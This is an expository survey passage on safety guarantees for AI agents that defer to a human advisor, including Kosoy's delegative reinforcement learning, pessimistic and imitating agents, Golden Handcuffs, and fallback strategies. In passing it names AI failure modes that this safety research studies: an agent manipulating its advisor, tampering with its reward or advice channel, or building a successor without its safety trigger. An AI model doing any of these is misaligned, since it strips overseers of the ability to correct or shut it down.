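An agent that only has to avoid catastrophe might do nothing useful. The first model also compares the agent and the advisor on the same inputs, so it leaves out the harm an action does by leading to worse situations later.

The extension by Plaut and colleagues, published in 2026 in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, covers Markov decision processes, in which each action earns a reward and affects the next state. The agent gets one attempt with no resets, and there can be infinitely many states, so it may never see the same one twice. Earlier guarantees of this kind, including Kosoy's, assumed a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about all of them.

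Regret is now the total reward the advisor would have earned in a separate run from the same starting point, minus the agent's total reward. In the Heaven or Hell problem, if the advisor would go to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is *T* − 1.

The same algorithm works here unchanged. It never receives payoffs, so its behavior can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The safety guarantee therefore holds simultaneously for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore use payoffs that represent the chance of moving into particular sets of states. An agent that is nearly as safe as the advisor under all these definitions must visit much the same states as the advisor, with similar probabilities.

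Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so if no set of states is more than one percentage point more likely for the advisor than for the agent, the agent loses at most about 0.01 per step by being in worse states. It can also lose reward by choosing worse actions in the states it reaches, but the proof bounds that loss too. Regret in the new model is at most *T* + 1 times the total added risk in the old model. Because the added risk shrinks as *T* grows, the average loss of reward per step shrinks too.

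Local generalization now has to hold for the agent's next state. If the agent copies the advisor's action from a nearby state, the probability of landing in any set of states may change by at most *L* times the distance between the two states.

### When the advisor is unsafe

An agent with zero regret is as safe as its advisor, which may itself be unsafe. If each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one over 1,000 requests is about 37%. In the running example, the advisor averages about three irreversible errors in 500 requests, so its chance of getting through all 500 without one is about 5%. The agent alone would have about a 2% chance. Asking helps, but an agent that copied the advisor perfectly would have no regret and still fail about 95% of the time.

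The danger is greater than it appears because the agent also copies the advisor's policy in rounds when it doesn't ask for help. Asking less often therefore doesn't reduce the number of decisions that depend on the advisor's judgment.

Measuring regret with logarithms prevents one misleading result. Suppose the advisor has a one-in-a-million chance of survival and the agent is certain to fail. If regret were the difference between their chances of survival, the agent's regret would be only one in a million. With logarithms, it is infinite. The agent still has to match the advisor's chance, but doing so would be worthless in practice.

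Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee needs a good advisor. They argue that high-stakes applications should employ one who is almost always safe, and that if nobody meets this standard, "perhaps that application should be avoided altogether." This is sensible, but it rules out many of the cases in which a designer would most want help. It is also hard to check whether an advisor is good enough, because the proof requires a lower limit on the advisor's payoff on every input, and an average such as the 94% in the running example can't establish that.

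Measuring even the average risk of catastrophe takes many tests. The table shows what different levels of risk mean over 1,000 decisions. It also shows how many independent test requests, all without a catastrophe, a designer would need to rule out a higher risk with 95% confidence.

| Advisor's risk per decision | Chance of surviving 1,000 decisions | Clean test requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | about 3,000 |
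| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | about 300,000 |

### Consistent mistakes and erratic ones

A consistently wrong advisor can satisfy every assumption of the theorems. Suppose a radiologist dismisses every faint shadow below a certain density, including some early tumors. This policy is fixed and simple, and it gives similar answers for similar scans. The agent will learn to predict it accurately, add almost no risk of its own, and gradually stop asking for help. Random requests don't reveal the problem, because they only test whether the agent agrees with the radiologist. Since the algorithm doesn't use payoffs or rewards, even discovering a missed tumor later wouldn't change its behavior.

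An erratic advisor causes a different problem. Suppose two road scenes are 0.01 apart and *L* is 1. In both, stopping is safe and driving on has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the advisor would stop in the first scene but drive on in the second, local generalization fails, because copying the second answer in the first scene adds 20 percentage points of risk and the assumption allows only one. An agent that has asked only about the second scene may copy that answer in the first and do much worse than the advisor, and the theorem no longer limits the difference.

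More requests in the same area don't necessarily fix this. Once the advisor has answered both "stop" and "drive on" in nearby scenes, the agent has a close match for either action, so the distance check accepts either one. The check therefore offers no protection where the advisor contradicts itself.

Disagreement between nearby answers is harmless when both actions are about equally safe. A driver who passes an obstacle on the left one day and on the right the next may still satisfy local generalization. A designer could send the advisor pairs of nearly identical cases and look for those where the answers differ and one of them is dangerous. This test requires a source of reference answers better than the advisor, and it can't find the radiologist's consistent mistake unless that source recognizes faint tumors.

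Erratic answers can also make the advisor's policy too complicated to learn. In the example of the doctor and the blood test, each switch in the doctor's answer can add as much as two percentage points of risk. If the doctor switches 50 times near the threshold, the bound rises to 100 percentage points, so there is no guarantee. The advisor's policy may also fall outside the class the agent started with, in which case the theorems don't apply.

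The assumption of a fixed policy is also doubtful when the advisor is a person. A radiologist's accuracy can change over a morning. It can also depend on which cases the agent sends, because people miss abnormalities more often when they are rare (the low-prevalence effect). The algorithm is also designed to ask for help less often over time. Bainbridge observed that industrial operators lose skills they rarely use, so an advisor who is asked less often may become less able to help with the unfamiliar cases the agent still sends.

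### Dimensions, distances and computing time

Even with an ideal advisor, the guarantee is weak when inputs have many dimensions. The table uses the request bound from the extension, leaving out factors that don't depend on *T*.

| Dimensions | Requests in a million steps | Share of steps | Steps needed before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 1 million |
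| 5 | 320,000 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% | 10²² |

The first paper's bound was looser still, at about 720,000 requests for ten dimensions. One of the omitted factors is the greatest distance between two states, raised to the power of the number of dimensions. For a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, this factor is 100,000. Including it makes the bound many times larger than the number of steps, so the bound no longer limits the number of requests.

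The regret bound has the same problem. With ten dimensions and a million steps, its main factor is also about 0.53, before it is multiplied by *L* and the complexity of the policies. A regret of 0.53 would mean the agent had only 59% of the advisor's chance of survival.

These numbers grow so quickly because the agent has to cover the space with requests. If it needs one answer in every cell with sides of 0.1, it needs 10 answers for a line of length 1, 100 for a unit square and 10 billion for a ten-dimensional unit cube. Irreversible errors don't cause this growth. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko (2012) obtained the same exponent for infinite state spaces where every error is recoverable.

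A real agent may do much better than these worst cases. A self-driving car, for example, meets only a tiny fraction of all possible camera images, and many of those are alike in the ways that matter. Plaut and colleagues also suggest starting with a set of recorded cases, so that the agent doesn't have to learn everything by asking for help. But neither point gives a designer a number to rely on.

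Measuring distance is probably a greater obstacle. The algorithm assumes that it can measure distance perfectly, which amounts to recognizing every unfamiliar input. Suppose an agent's measure places a school bus with flashing lights close to an ordinary parked bus. If the advisor once approved driving past the parked bus, the agent can drive past the school bus without asking. Plaut and colleagues call perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs a major open problem. A designer can lower the threshold to make the agent ask more often, but this doesn't help if the measured distance between a new danger and something safe is close to zero.

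The list of candidate policies is also impractically long. For one-dimensional inputs, a million rounds and a VC dimension of only 2, the first paper's bound on the list's length is about 170 billion. The algorithm has to consult the whole list when it updates the weights. The theorems also assume that the agent sees everything relevant about its current state and that the advisor is available whenever the agent asks. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

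### Using the result in a design

The guarantee only limits how much worse the agent does than the advisor, so the designer has to establish separately that the advisor is safe. If tests show that the advisor has a 99% chance of getting through a deployment safely, and the agent's regret is at most 0.02, the agent's chance is about 97%. If the advisor's chance is 37%, the same regret leaves the agent with about 36%. Reducing the regret further would hardly help in the second case, so the designer should improve the advisor first.

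For most real systems, nobody can calculate a useful bound on the regret either, but the algorithm's structure is still worth copying. A system that asks for help only when its policy has low confidence can miss unfamiliar inputs on which the policy is confidently wrong. Asking only about unfamiliar inputs would let it keep making the same mistake on familiar ones. Checking for familiarity and occasionally asking at random addresses both problems, as long as the advisor's answers are good.

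The designer can also use random requests to check the advisor, by sending some of them to both the advisor and a better source. The algorithm has no such step because it treats the advisor's answer as the standard.

Other approaches require less of the advisor. Kosoy's guarantee holds even if the advisor only occasionally takes the best action, as long as the advisor's actions are safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) uses no advisor, since a capable one may be too expensive or unavailable, and instead lets the agent abstain when an input looks unfamiliar.

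## How weak an advisor can be before safety guarantees fail

The guarantee of Plaut and colleagues is of little use when the advisor is weak. Kosoy and others have tried to prove useful guarantees for weaker advisors. Kosoy wants the agent to do almost as well as the best possible policy, which requires an advisor with some real strengths. Other researchers only want the agent to do as well as its advisor, and they require little more of the advisor than that it not cause a catastrophe.

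### An advisor who usually picks the best action

Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the strongest assumption about the advisor. The advisor knows how the environment works and what is rewarding, while the agent knows neither. The agent can ask the advisor to act at any time, and it learns what is worth doing from the advisor's actions.

The advisor can be an imperfect *soft maximizer*, who chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(*β* × value). The value is the long-run reward still available after the action, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a larger *β* means a stronger preference for better actions. If *t* is roughly the number of steps the agent plans ahead, *β* has to grow faster than *t*^(2/3). Kosoy proved that the agent's reward then approaches that of the best policy as *t* grows.

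Suppose the advisor chooses among three actions. One gives a reward of 1, another gives a reward of 0, and neither has any later effect. The third leads to a trap, where the reward is 0 forever. If *t* is a million and *β* is 100,000, the advisor picks the rewarding action about 52.5% of the time and the useless one about 47.5%, because one wasted step in a million hardly matters. The chance of picking the trap is about e^(−100,000), which has more than 43,000 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

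The agent doesn't know which action is which. It asks for help on roughly *t*^(2/3) steps, here about 10,000, and from then on repeats the action the advisor chose most often. The advisor alone would lose about half the possible reward, while the agent would lose at most about 10% of it, ignoring constants.

A commenter on the post objected that an advisor that is a soft maximizer takes every action with some positive probability, including entering the trap. An agent that relies on this advisor would then also enter the trap with positive probability, and its expected loss would grow in proportion to time. Kosoy replied that the objection assumes the advisor's policy is fixed. In the theorem, the advisor becomes more careful as the agent plans further ahead, so the chance of entering a trap shrinks toward zero.

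With this reply the theorem holds, but the objection still applies to real advisors, who don't become more careful just because a system will run for longer. Suppose a person has a fixed one-in-a-million chance of choosing a trap at each request. The risk of at least one trap is about 1% if the agent plans for a million steps and makes 10,000 requests, but about 63% if it plans for a billion steps and makes a million requests. The assumption also requires mistakes to become exponentially rarer as they become more harmful. Radiologists and baggage screeners don't fit this, since they miss a larger share of dangers when dangers are rare.

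Kosoy also considers an advisor who is uncertain about the environment but has beliefs about it. If those beliefs are well calibrated, so that events the advisor thinks 70% likely happen 70% of the time, the agent eventually does as well as anyone could with the same beliefs. The agent can still drive onto an unsound bridge that the advisor had good reason to trust.

### An advisor who is merely sane

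In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* and the 2019 paper, Kosoy no longer requires the best action to be the advisor's most likely choice. In every state, a *sane* advisor never takes an action that leads to a trap, and takes the best long-run action with a probability above some minimum *ε*, such as 5%. In exchange, the agent must be able to see the rewards itself, and the environment must have finitely many states and actions.

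The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it. One of them has to be true. At regular intervals, the agent draws a hypothesis at random, giving likelier ones a better chance, and follows the policy that would be best if it were true.

Before each step, the agent checks its planned action against every remaining hypothesis. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take this action, the action might lead to a trap, so the agent asks the advisor to act instead. The agent then updates its beliefs and drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold *η*. If it drops the one it was following, then until the interval ends it takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining hypotheses, and asks for help when there are none.

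In the earlier example, B leads to a trap under the first hypothesis and A leads to one under the second. If the agent draws the first hypothesis, it plans to take A. A sane advisor would never take A under the second hypothesis, so the agent asks the advisor to act. The advisor takes A, which rules out the second hypothesis, and the agent never needs to ask again.

With more hypotheses, the agent still learns at least a minimum amount from each request about which one is true. Its initial uncertainty about *N* equally likely hypotheses is ln *N*, so the expected number of requests is at most about ln *N*/(*ηε*), however long the agent runs. For ten hypotheses, with *ε* at 0.1 and *η* at 0.01, that limit is about 2,300 requests. The agent has up to a 9% chance of dropping the true hypothesis, after which its safety check may fail. Lowering *η* to 0.001 cuts that maximum chance to 0.9% but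 raises the limit on expected requests to about 23,000.

The agent can do much better than its advisor because it also learns from results. Suppose a doctor chooses at random among ten harmless treatments, only one of which works. This doctor is sane by Kosoy's definition but cures only 10% of patients. The agent learns from the doctor that the treatments are safe, and from the results which one works, so it can eventually cure nearly everyone.

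The 2019 paper's bounds on this agent are weak in practice. The bound on the share of reward lost shrinks only with the fourth root of the planning horizon, and it grows with the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, two actions and *ε* at 0.1, the agent would have to plan for about 280 billion steps before the bound fell to 10%, even if we set the unknown constant to 1.

### Corrupt states

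Both conditions assume that the advisor's actions and the rewards are always informative. Kosoy relaxes this assumption by allowing corrupt states, which can also arise when the agent manipulates its advisor. The theorem places no conditions on the advisor in these states.

Before that point, the advisor must never take an action that could lead to corruption, and there must be a best policy that avoids corruption. The proof can then treat corruption as one more trap, with zero reward from then on, which the agent avoids like the others. According to MIRI, the agent will therefore never tamper with its reward or advice channel and, by similar reasoning, it is protected from harmful changes to itself.

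The safety guarantees hold only if corruption is avoidable. The power cut in San Francisco would have disrupted the advice regardless of what the cars or the remote workers did. If every available action carries some risk of an outage, no advisor can meet the condition. An employee who opens a malicious email once in ten thousand times also fails to meet it.

Kosoy concedes in the *Merely Sane Advisor* post that the requirement is "still unrealistic for humans in the real world." The requirement assumes the advisor can already avoid any catastrophe, which leaves out the cases where people would most want an AI's help. If a catastrophe might happen on any day until someone prevents it, every delay reduces long-run value. A sane advisor would then have to know the best way to prevent it and act at once.

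### An advisor who can't prevent the catastrophe

Kosoy's *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (2017) covers this situation. It divides the uncorrupted states into *dangerous* ones, where a catastrophe threatens, and *safe* ones, where someone has dealt with the threat. In dangerous states, a catastrophe may strike at a small rate *δ* per step whatever anyone does, and the advisor may make a harmful mistake with probability *δ*. Kosoy proved that in some settings the agent prevents the catastrophe with probability close to 1, while the advisor acting alone fails with probability close to 1.

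Kosoy's example works like a safe with a secret code. Suppose the code has 20 binary digits, so about a million codes are possible. At each step, someone can add a digit, delete the last one or, once all 20 are in place, confirm the code. Confirming the right code ends the danger permanently, and confirming a wrong one causes the catastrophe. The catastrophe also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening by itself at each step.

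The advisor doesn't know the code and adds or deletes digits at random, but it can judge a complete code fairly well. It confirms a correct code half the time and otherwise deletes a digit, and it confirms a wrong code only once in 10,000 times.

On average, the catastrophe happens within 10,000 steps. The advisor can try at most about 5,000 complete codes in that time, so the chance of even reaching the right one is below 1%.

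Suppose the agent has a list of ten codes, one of which is right. It can enter each code itself, because the advisor might have added any of those digits. Confirming a code could be fatal, so the agent leaves that step to the advisor. If the advisor deletes a digit, the agent puts it back and asks again, up to five times, before trying the next code. This takes about 240 steps on average, and the agent succeeds about 97% of the time.

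The agent does better because it has a short list of candidates. If it had to try all million codes, it would almost certainly fail too. Kosoy compares the string of digits to a plan that the advisor may or may not approve. The example therefore applies to an advisor who can't devise a good plan but can recognize one.

The advisor must be able to recognize bad plans. If it confirmed wrong codes 10% of the time instead of once in 10,000, the same strategy would end in catastrophe about three-quarters of the time. Testers in Anthropic's coding study approved far more than 10% of the dangerous commands they saw.

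The general theorem is also much weaker than the small example suggests. In Kosoy's version, the danger at each step shrinks as the code gets longer, and the bound on the agent's chance of failure is proportional to one over the fourth root of the code's length. Ignoring constants, the code would need 10,000 digits for the bound to reach 10%.

In safe states, the advisor still has to avoid every action that destroys long-run value, which Kosoy considers reasonably realistic. The agent only has to be able to bring about a situation that the advisor would endorse, that preserves most of what is valuable, and that contains no further threat the advisor couldn't handle. This demands much less than preventing the original catastrophe, but it is hard to check in advance. For example, if the agent prevents a pandemic by building a new kind of laboratory, the advisor must be able to run that laboratory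 safely afterwards.

Timeline-driven delegative reinforcement learning, a later scheme in this line of work, still needs people to give well-calibrated estimates of the chance of success, according to a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*.

### An advisor who doesn't cause the catastrophe

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) lower the agent's goal to matching the advisor, which lets them avoid assuming that the advisor is sane or even competent. Their agent avoids danger by being pessimistic about anything new.

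The agent assigns a probability to each of its many models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their total probability reaches a fixed threshold, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. Suppose a driver's agent can stay on its usual road, for a reward of 0.8, or cross an untested bridge. One model, with a probability of 70%, predicts a reward of 1 for the bridge. Another, at 27%, predicts 0.9, and the last, at 3%, predicts that the bridge will collapse, for a reward of 0. At 95% pessimism, the agent considers only the first two models and crosses the bridge. At 99%, it also considers the third and stays on the road.

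A pessimistic agent would never discover anything better than what it already does, so the advisor has to explore. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the advisor at random, according to its beliefs. It asks for help if the advisor would beat the agent's worst-case value in that world by at least a randomly drawn margin. It also asks when every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

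Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the advisor and that its chance of asking for help approaches zero. The agent can also do better than the advisor. For example, if the advisor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails and heads gives twice the reward, the agent comes to choose heads more than half the time.

The main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause an event that has never happened. For any event simple enough to compute, the agent has a model in which the world works normally until the event occurs and the reward is zero forever after. No observation can count against this model until the event happens. If the agent is pessimistic enough to consider the model, it will avoid the event or leave the decision to the advisor.

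The required pessimism can be extreme. The agent's chance of breaking this rule is at most (1 − *b*)/*w*, where *b* is its degree of pessimism and *w* is the probability it initially gives to the model in which the event ruins everything. If *w* is one in a million, *b* must be above 99.999999% to guarantee a chance below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the advisor act for a while first, which would raise the agent's belief in the true model and improve the bound.

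This theorem allows the advisor to be weak in one respect, because the advisor doesn't have to recognize the danger. A person may not realize that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster, but may still be very unlikely to take all of those actions by accident. The designer doesn't have to describe the disaster either.

But the protection ends once the advisor has caused the event. When the remote worker in Austin answered "No" and the car drove past the school bus, passing a stopped school bus was no longer unprecedented. A pessimistic agent might still avoid doing so because of the reward, but the theorem would no longer apply. An advisor who occasionally makes bad mistakes therefore removes the protection against the events those mistakes cause.

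### When the advisor makes a rare mistake

If an advisor has even a one-in-a-billion chance of entering a particular trap, the algorithm in Kosoy's 2019 paper gives no limit on the agent's chance of entering it, because the algorithm only checks whether the advisor would ever take an action. If the trap looks rewarding, the agent may go straight into it. The proof avoids this by requiring the advisor's probability to be exactly zero. It can be extended to an advisor whose unsafe actions are much rarer than the best ones, but the designer must then know roughly how common each is to get a useful bound.

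Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, avoid the problem by having the agent imitate the advisor rather than pursue rewards. The agent keeps a set of plausible models of the advisor and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model gives A and B 50% each, and another gives A 40% and B 60%. The agent takes A 40% of the time and B 50% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 10%.

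As long as the true model is in the plausible set, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action than the advisor would be in the same situation. If the advisor has a one-in-a-billion chance of stepping into a trap, the imitator's chance is at most one in a billion at each step. The method also works on a small example, with about half a million possible models of a travel agent who picks four restaurant features for each of three clients. But the imitator, unlike Kosoy's agent, can't discover a better policy than the advisor's.

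Developers of language models combine reward and imitation in a less demanding way, by training the model to earn rewards but penalizing it for moving too far from a base model that only predicts text. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* (2025) shows that this penalty is unreliable for an advanced agent when the base model is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy. One reason is that, in unfamiliar situations, a good predictor gives a non-negligible probability to many actions, including ones the trusted person would never take, so the penalty for those actions is small.

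### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents a simpler way to make an agent pessimistic. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as −*L*, for some large *L*. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose.

The agent is a version of AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce and gives more weight to shorter programs. It normally takes the action with the highest expected reward. A *safety trigger* hands control to an advisor for one step whenever the best expected value falls to −1 or below. If *L* is 1,000, a 0.2% chance of receiving −1,000 forever sets off the trigger.

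The agent also needs to learn from its advisors what works. At step *t*, it hands control to a randomly chosen advisor with probability *t*^(−1/3), for periods that slowly get longer. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent becomes competitive with the best of its advisors, excluding those it hardly ever chooses, at all but roughly *T*^(2/3) of the first *T* steps. The earlier pessimistic agent has only one advisor and no guaranteed rate of learning.

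The share of actions that advisors choose approaches zero, but very slowly. If the agent plans about 100 steps ahead (a discount factor *γ* of 0.99), advisors still choose about 70% of its actions around the millionth step. This share falls to 10% only after about 50 billion steps.

The safety trigger adds a limited number of steps to this. Over the agent's entire lifetime, the expected number is at most

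*L*/(1 − *γ*) × ln(1/*w*)

where *w* is the agent's initial belief in the true environment. With *L* at 1,000, *γ* at 0.99 and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound is about 7 million steps. It requires that the true environment never give a negative reward.

The safety theorem is stronger than Cohen and Hutter's because it holds with certainty. If *L* is at least 2^(*K* + *C*), the agent's own policy is never the first to cause an event that a program of *K* bits can recognize. *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. The theorem holds because the agent can't rule out that the first occurrence of a simple event marks the start of endless losses. The agent gives more weight to events with short descriptions, so a large enough *L* makes the expected value drop below −1.

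A larger *L* can also protect against an advisor's occasional mistakes. If *L* is a thousand times the required minimum, the theorem guarantees that the agent's own policy won't cause any of the first 36 occurrences of the event. An advisor could therefore cause it a few times without setting a precedent for the agent.

But each additional bit in the event's description doubles both the required *L* and the bound on safety requests. An event that takes 1,000 bits to describe needs an *L* of at least 10^301, which makes the bound useless. Recognizing a stopped school bus in camera images may well take a program longer than 1,000 bits. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments are needed to show whether a realistic system can be both safe and useful.

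The agent also can't tell good new events from bad ones. If curing a disease would be unprecedented and the agent's advisors can't do it, the agent may not do it either. More capable advisors would help, but someone would have to establish that they are safe.

### Taking over a situation someone else created

For these agents, a safe advisor is one who never causes the catastrophe, but the advisor doesn't control everything that happens before the agent asks for help. Suppose an agent is driving at 120 km/h on a dry motorway, as its advisor has often done, when the road ahead turns icy. The agent has never encountered ice, so it hands over control. The advisor would have slowed down a kilometer earlier, but now brakes, and the car skids into a barrier.

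The skid does not contradict the Golden Handcuffs theorem, because the advisor was in control when it began. The advisor may still have acted reasonably, since someone who would never have caused a crash driving alone may have no safe action left after taking over. Cohen and Hutter's theorem has the same gap, because it allows the advisor to cause the event.

Ebtekar and Cohen list as unresolved the question of how weak an advisor can be before safety guarantees fail. Their guarantee needs advisors who never cause a bad event "even as each mentor inherits the past actions of other policies." Those policies include the agent and the other advisors. At a safety trigger, the algorithm lets any advisor take over, not necessarily the best one for the situation, so each must be safe after any other has acted.

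Evidence on pilots and drivers who had to take over at short notice suggests that this requirement is demanding. How safely people perform when they have been in control throughout is weak evidence of how safely they handle such takeovers. A designer should therefore test the advisor from situations the agent has created, and measure how often a safe action still exists when the advisor takes over.

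Kosoy's theorems handle the problem by assuming that the advisor is sane, which requires avoiding traps in every state, including those the agent reaches by following a policy the advisor would never have chosen. An advisor who knows nothing about nuclear reactors, for example, is unlikely to meet this requirement when the agent is halfway through building one, even if they would meet it in an ordinary office.

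Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might create a successor without the safety trigger. An advisor who then takes over the original agent can shut it down but may be powerless to stop the successor.

### What each result requires

The table leaves out technical conditions on the environment. The benchmark is what the agent's performance approaches if the assumptions hold.

| Result | What the advisor has to be like | Benchmark | Can a computer run it? |
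|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative inverse reinforcement learning | Prefers better actions, and avoids traps more reliably as the agent plans further ahead | Best possible policy | No practical method for general environments |
| Merely sane advisor | Never enters a trap, and sometimes takes the best action in every state | Best possible policy | Yes, with a short list of hypotheses |
| Sane advisor with corrupt states | Also never risks corrupting the advice or reward | Best possible policy | Yes, with a short list of hypotheses |
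| Catastrophe mitigation | Rarely does harm in dangerous states and sometimes takes the right step, and is sane once the danger is over | Best possible policy | In principle, with a short list of hypotheses |
| Pessimistic agent | Never causes the catastrophe, even after the agent has acted | At least the advisor | Only with very simple models of the world |
| Imitation with requests | Rarely causes the catastrophe | The advisor | Yes, in small examples |
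| Golden Handcuffs | No advisor causes the catastrophe, even after the agent or another advisor has acted | At least the best advisor | No, only approximations |

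## What to do when neither the agent nor the advisor is reliable

Every guarantee for weak advisors requires the advisor to be reliable in some way, such as never entering a trap. On some requests, the designer can't count on even that and the agent's own answer is no better, so the agent needs a way to stop.

In the earlier example with catastrophes, the expected loss per request is 1.39 if the agent acts on its own answer and 4.26 if it follows the advisor's. Stopping is therefore best whenever the loss from stopping, including the forgone benefit and any harm from delay, is below 1.39. If that loss is 0.5 per request, the total over 500 requests is 250, compared with 695 for the agent's answers and 2,130 for the advisor's. If it is 2, the agent should act on its own answer.

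These figures are averages, so the best choice can differ from case to case. Where the agent's risk of catastrophe is 0.1% instead of 1%, its expected loss from going ahead is about 0.49, so it should go ahead even if the loss from stopping is only 0.5.

*Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) tests this three-way choice on simulated household tasks. After each step, a controller lets a language model continue, hands the task to the stronger GPT-5.4, or quits. Success scores 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, with small penalties for handing over and for each step. Apart from those penalties, quitting is best when neither model has a better than even chance of success. Handing over every task gave a 40% success rate, lower than the rate from handing over about a third of them, so the stronger model is evidently not always the better choice.

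An agent already in trouble can use a safe default, wait for a better advisor or gather more information. If these aren't enough, the designer can change the task so that the agent takes smaller steps or asks earlier. The last option is not to attempt the task.

### Using a safe default

A safe default has to work without the advisor and stay safe wherever the agent might use it. Leaving a file unchanged usually qualifies. Stopping a car is safe on a quiet street but not on a railway crossing, so the car may need several defaults and a reliable way to choose among them.

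In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut show how an agent with a safe default can learn without an advisor. In each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or *commits* (follows a policy it already has). Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent observes the reward of committing only when it commits, so it learns nothing by abstaining.

Cautious learning is possible if the policy earns a positive reward on the most familiar input and the reward for committing changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between inputs. The agent then loses at most *Ld* by committing at distance *d* from the most familiar input, so it can limit its losses by staying close to that input.

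For a run of *T* rounds with *n*-dimensional inputs, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a ball of radius ln *T* around the most familiar input, and divide it into cubes with sides of length *T*^(−1/(*n* + 2)).
2. Abstain on any input outside these cubes.
3. Inside a cube, commit and keep an average of the rewards.
4. Abstain in that cube permanently once the average is clearly negative, after allowing for chance and for differences within the cube.

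With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the radius is about 13.8 and the agent learns separately in about 2,800 intervals. A single mistake reduces the reward by at most about 13.8*L*. Liaw and Plaut treat such a loss as recoverable because it is tiny compared with the reward available over a million rounds.

That meaning of "recoverable" won't suit every application. The radius grows with *T*, so the algorithm allows worse individual errors in a longer deployment. If no single error may cause a loss greater than 5 and *L* is 1, the designer should keep the radius at about 5 however long the agent runs. The agent also isn't especially cautious inside the ball, where it keeps committing until the evidence of harm is clear.

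Regret here compares the agent with one that always knows whether to commit. Apart from constants, the bound is

(*L* + *σ*²) × *T*^((*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)) × (ln *T*)^(*n* + 1) + *T* × (share of inputs farther away than ln *T*)

where *σ* measures the noise in the rewards. The first term covers the cost of learning inside the ball. The second is the price of abstaining outside it, where each abstention can forgo a reward of up to 1. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average regret per round approaches zero as *T* grows.

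The share of inputs on which the agent abstains can approach zero very slowly. If the share of inputs beyond distance *r* is 1/*r*, the agent abstains on about 7% of inputs in a run of a million rounds and still on 5% in a run of a billion. The number of rounds needed to learn is an even bigger problem. With one-dimensional inputs and *L* + *σ*² equal to 1, the first term doesn't fall to 10% of the number of rounds until about 350 billion rounds, ignoring constants. In two dimensions, a million rounds provide fewer than two inputs per square on average.

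Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution can't always succeed. If every input is at distance *T*, committing might gain 1 each time or lose about *LT* on the first attempt. As in the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent that never commits may forgo *T* in total, but committing even once risks that loss.

The guarantee also assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, that the agent knows *L* and the noise level, and that abstaining is always worth 0. The San Francisco power cut would have violated the first and last of these assumptions.

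### Waiting for a better advisor

Waiting is safe only if a better advisor will arrive in time and the agent can stay out of danger until then. If waiting is dangerous, the designer has to compare its risks with those of acting.

Suppose a car has stopped in a traffic lane, where each minute carries a 0.5% risk of a serious collision. Following the present advisor now carries a 4% risk of catastrophe, while a better advisor can answer in three minutes. Waiting that long carries about a 1.5% risk, plus the later advisor's own risk of error. If the later advisor's risk is 1%, the total is about 2.5% and the car should wait. If it is 4%, the total is about 5.4% and waiting is more dangerous than following the present advisor. With a later advisor at 1%, waiting six minutes is still slightly safer than acting now, but waiting seven is not.

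The comparison should also include the agent acting on its own answer, which had an expected cost of 1.39 earlier. Waiting three minutes for even a perfect advisor would be slightly worse, at 1.49.

An outsider who waits before intervening can also give an agent time to correct itself. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that language-model agents often recover from errors within a few steps. This is a good reason to wait when those steps are reversible, but not when the next one might delete a database.

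### Gathering more information

More information helps if it comes from a source that neither the agent nor the advisor has used, such as a scan from another angle, and if the agent can consult that source without doing harm.

The agent also has to know when to stop searching. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can search old records for a missing detail or ask a busy person. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the detail, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search succeeds with probability 25%. The chance that the next search succeeds falls to 17% after one failure, 10% after two and 6% after three, because each failure makes it more likely that the detail isn't there. If finding the detail saves eight times the effort of a search, the agent should search at most twice.

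Checking again can also make things worse. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) compares runs that continue from the same point with and without querying the environment again. The extra query caused some runs to succeed and others to fail. Using it selectively raised one model's success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that corrections from a critic model consistently harmed agents that usually succeeded, and added only one to three points for agents that usually failed.

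If the agent finds useful evidence, it can pass that evidence to the advisor without adding its own verdict. This approach worked best in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study.

### Breaking up an irreversible step

An agent can often do most of a dangerous task reversibly. It can write an email without sending it, or move files to a holding folder before deleting them. This requires a way to undo each early step and a check before the final one.

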